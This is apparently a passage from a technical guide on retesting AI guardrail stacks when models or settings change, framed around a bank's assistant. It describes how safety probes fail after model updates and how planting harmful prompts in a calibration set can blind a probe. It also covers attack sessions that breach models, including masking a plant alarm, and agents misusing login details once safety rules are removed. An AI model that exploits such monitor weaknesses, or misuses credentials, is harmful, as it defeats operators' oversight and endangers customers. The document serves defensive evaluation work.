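The numbers support a narrower conclusion than "this stack helps one model and harms the other". With 72 sessions per setting, the 9.8-point rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a 95% margin of about 16 points, and its overall rise of 2.1 points has a margin of about 8. Either could be chance. To show that a stack's effect depends on the model, an evaluator has to compare the two effects. If $b$ is the old model's breach rate and $b'$ the new one's, the difference is

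$$\Delta = (b'_{\text{on}} - b'_{\text{off}}) - (b_{\text{on}} - b_{\text{off}})$$

For the full stack, with GPT-5.4-mini as the old model, Δ is 9.0 points with a margin of about 10.5, so the result doesn't establish a difference. For the advisor in the setting with the largest gap, Δ is 29.2 points with a margin of about 19. This is evidence of a difference, although Lee and colleagues chose the setting because of its large gap. They also used one random seed per model and generated new attacks for each, so some of the gap may be due to chance differences in the attacks.

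The advisor lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's breaches in the remaining three settings, but it raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 16.7 points when the plant was leaking and had no optional guardrails. Averaged over all four comparisons, it lowered breaches by about 3 points for both models. These results give little reason to call the advisor good for one model and bad for the other, but they do suggest that a stage may not have the same effect in an untested configuration. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven stages also gave quite different results with Vicuna and Llama-2.

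### The same attacks on four models

A second experiment removed the attacker's luck by sending 149 recorded attack sessions, word for word, to four models.

| Model | Breach rate in the replay |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in the replay, although it had the higher breach rate of the two models in the grid (37.5% against 23.7%). The two experiments used different sets of sessions, and recorded messages cannot adapt to a new model's replies. A replay compares models fairly on those messages, but it gives little evidence of how well each would resist an attacker who adapts to its replies. The replay also contains no sessions from the setting that produced the 1.4% and 43.1% results, so it cannot confirm them.

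Of the 149 sessions, 50 breached at least one model and none breached all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, but the overlap is close to what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at their observed rates, about 55 sessions would breach at least one and almost certainly none would breach all four. Each model also ran only once, so it is unclear how many sessions would have ended differently if the same model had run again.

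An operator who compares models only by their total breach rates can miss differences that matter. The totals for Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini were similar, at 12.1% and 11.4%, but of 18 sessions that tried to mask an alarm on the plant's pressure system, seven breached Gemma and one breached GPT-5.4-mini.

### Probes that read the model's internal signals

A stage depends most directly on the model when it reads the model's internal signals, as the probe at the front of Anthropic's cascade does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of such probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a related release without changing the probe or threshold.

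In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The worst rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in a cascade would send the next stage 15 times as many harmless requests. In the test where the share fell, the probe's detection of harmful prompts also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Eight of the ten rises came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a raw base model into one that follows instructions. In the second half, eight of the nine updates started from a model that already followed instructions, which is closer to a vendor's ordinary upgrade, and two of those eight caused problems.

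An engineer could easily miss these failures because AUC, which measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.006. The new model had shifted and stretched the scores but kept their ranking, so the old threshold was in the wrong place.

To fix this, the operator scores a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine tests of the first half, this brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target. The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so when Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score. The probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

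Some updates damage the ranking as well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) counted how often a frozen probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05. This happened in about 2% of cases after compressing the model's weights to save memory, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Duan recommends a new validation by default after fine-tuning. The operator should check the threshold as well as the ranking, because Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 of Shire and Kim's updates.

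### Protection that only the old model made redundant

A new model can also expose an earlier mistake. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four written rules against using another person's login details, then let an automated process delete rules if the agent still seemed safe. In one run, the process deleted three of the rules, and the agent then misused login details in 2.5% of tests. With the same shortened instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, did so in 57.5% of tests, and two stronger models did so in at most 5%.

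These rules are instructions to the model, not guardrails in the sense used here, and Qwen3-30B could complete only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. But the bank could make the same mistake by deleting a stage that blocked only what the old model had already refused. The risk is especially high if the bank switches to a smaller model at busy times. So and colleagues fixed the problem by accepting a deletion only if the agent stayed safe with each remaining rule removed in turn. The bank should repeat its one-stage-removed tests with every model it uses, including the fallback.

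### What official guidance asks for

Governments and standards bodies have started asking for retesting. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires operators who follow it to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and to review security risks whenever a setting changes. It also recommends logging changes to system prompts and being able to restore a known good state. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard, repeats the provisions on settings and restoration.

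Financial companies in Singapore will have firmer obligations. Their regulator issued guidelines on managing AI risk in October 2026, and the requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* explains that the draft asked institutions to test outside suppliers' AI in their own use case and with their own data. That would rule out relying on a vendor's figures for a guardrail.

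*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that developers should reassess safeguards regularly even if they have changed nothing, because attackers find new methods. These provisions require operators to retest but don't specify which tests to run.

### Which change calls for which tests

The bank needs one version number for the whole stack, covering the model, system prompt, thresholds, every stage and the order in which the stages run. This is harder with hosted models because their makers disclose little about how often they update them, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. The bank should request a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, and replay a few hundred saved messages every day to catch unannounced changes.

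| Change | What to run | What a narrower test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a fine-tuned, compressed or fallback version | Replayed attacks, fresh attacks on the whole stack, ordinary requests, each stage removed in turn, new thresholds for probes | Output that a stage no longer recognises |
| System prompt | The replay, with guardrails on and off | More refusals by the model itself |
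| Threshold | Saved scores, then full runs of the requests that the stage newly allows | What later stages do with requests they never used to receive |
| Order or combining rule | Order tests and injected faults, then the replay | Skipped stages and missing shared fields |
| Version of one stage | That stage on the text it receives inside the stack, its pairings with stages that share its fields, then the replay | A score of 0.8 that no longer means what other stages assume |
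| Traffic | A newly labelled sample of recent messages | Everything, if the test uses only old messages |

The table saves work on small changes. If the bank edits only an output check, it can run the new version on saved replies without calling the model. It can't reuse saved replies after changing the model, because the new model will write different ones. If the bank updates a further check, it should also repeat the comparison with fixed verdicts that exposed the problem with BARBICAN's arbitrator.

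Changes in traffic are the hardest to notice because no engineer makes them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an alarm for when a classifier's input no longer resembles the data used to calibrate it. The bank can use such an alarm to decide when to label a new sample, but the alarm alone does not justify changing a threshold, because the classifier may still work well on the new messages.

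### Comparing the old stack with the new one

The bank should send the same requests to both versions and count the ones whose outcome changes. Let $g$ be the number of harmful requests that only the new version lets through, and $l$ the number that only the old version lets through. Over $n$ requests, the breach rate rises by $(g-l)/n$, with a 95% margin of about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

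Suppose the bank replays 2,000 harmful requests. The old stack lets through 100 and the new one 118, with 30 new breaches and 12 old ones that no longer succeed. The rise is 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.6, so the new stack is probably worse. If the bank had tested each version on a different set of 2,000, the margin would have been 1.4 points, too wide to distinguish the same rise from chance. Engineers can also read the 30 new breaches to find out which stage changed its verdict. Replaying legitimate requests and comparing the refusals in the same way measures the change in false refusals.

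The bank again needs a baseline from running the old version twice. The recorded attacks bias the comparison in favour of the new version, because attackers designed them against the old one. Whenever testers replay them after a change of model, they therefore also need to create new attacks, putting the same effort into attacking each version.

### Release and rollback

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a sensible release process for its agent guardrail system. Engineers edit a copy of the policy, never the version in use. The copy must meet preset limits for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, and engineers validate it on different examples from those that prompted the edit. The new version then records verdicts without enforcing them before it takes over a limited share of decisions.

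Recording a new component's output without acting on it works better for testing a guardrail than a model. Customers reply to what the old model wrote, so after the first turn the new model is continuing conversations that might have gone differently if customers had seen its own answers.

A limited release has a gap too, because it gives the new stack too few harmful messages to measure a breach rate. If the bank handles 100,000 messages a day and sends 5% of them to the new stack, about five a day will be harmful at the earlier rate of one in a thousand. The bank therefore has to measure that rate before release. The 5,000 messages a day are still enough to reveal a jump in blocks, escalations, errors or waiting times.

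The bank should write down its rollback limits before it sees results it might want to defend. It could go back to the old version if blocks or escalations double, if reviewers start missing deadlines, or if a planted account number reaches the model. The bank should also investigate if a stage suddenly blocks much less, though the cause may be harmless, such as a new model that writes fewer bad replies.

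To roll back, the bank has to restore the whole previous version, because the old model with the new thresholds is another untested combination. It should discard verdicts that the new version cached, but keep data such as the latest list of scam accounts, because reverting that data would reopen old gaps. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the bank needs a fallback it has already tested, such as answering stock questions with prepared replies and sending letters to human review.
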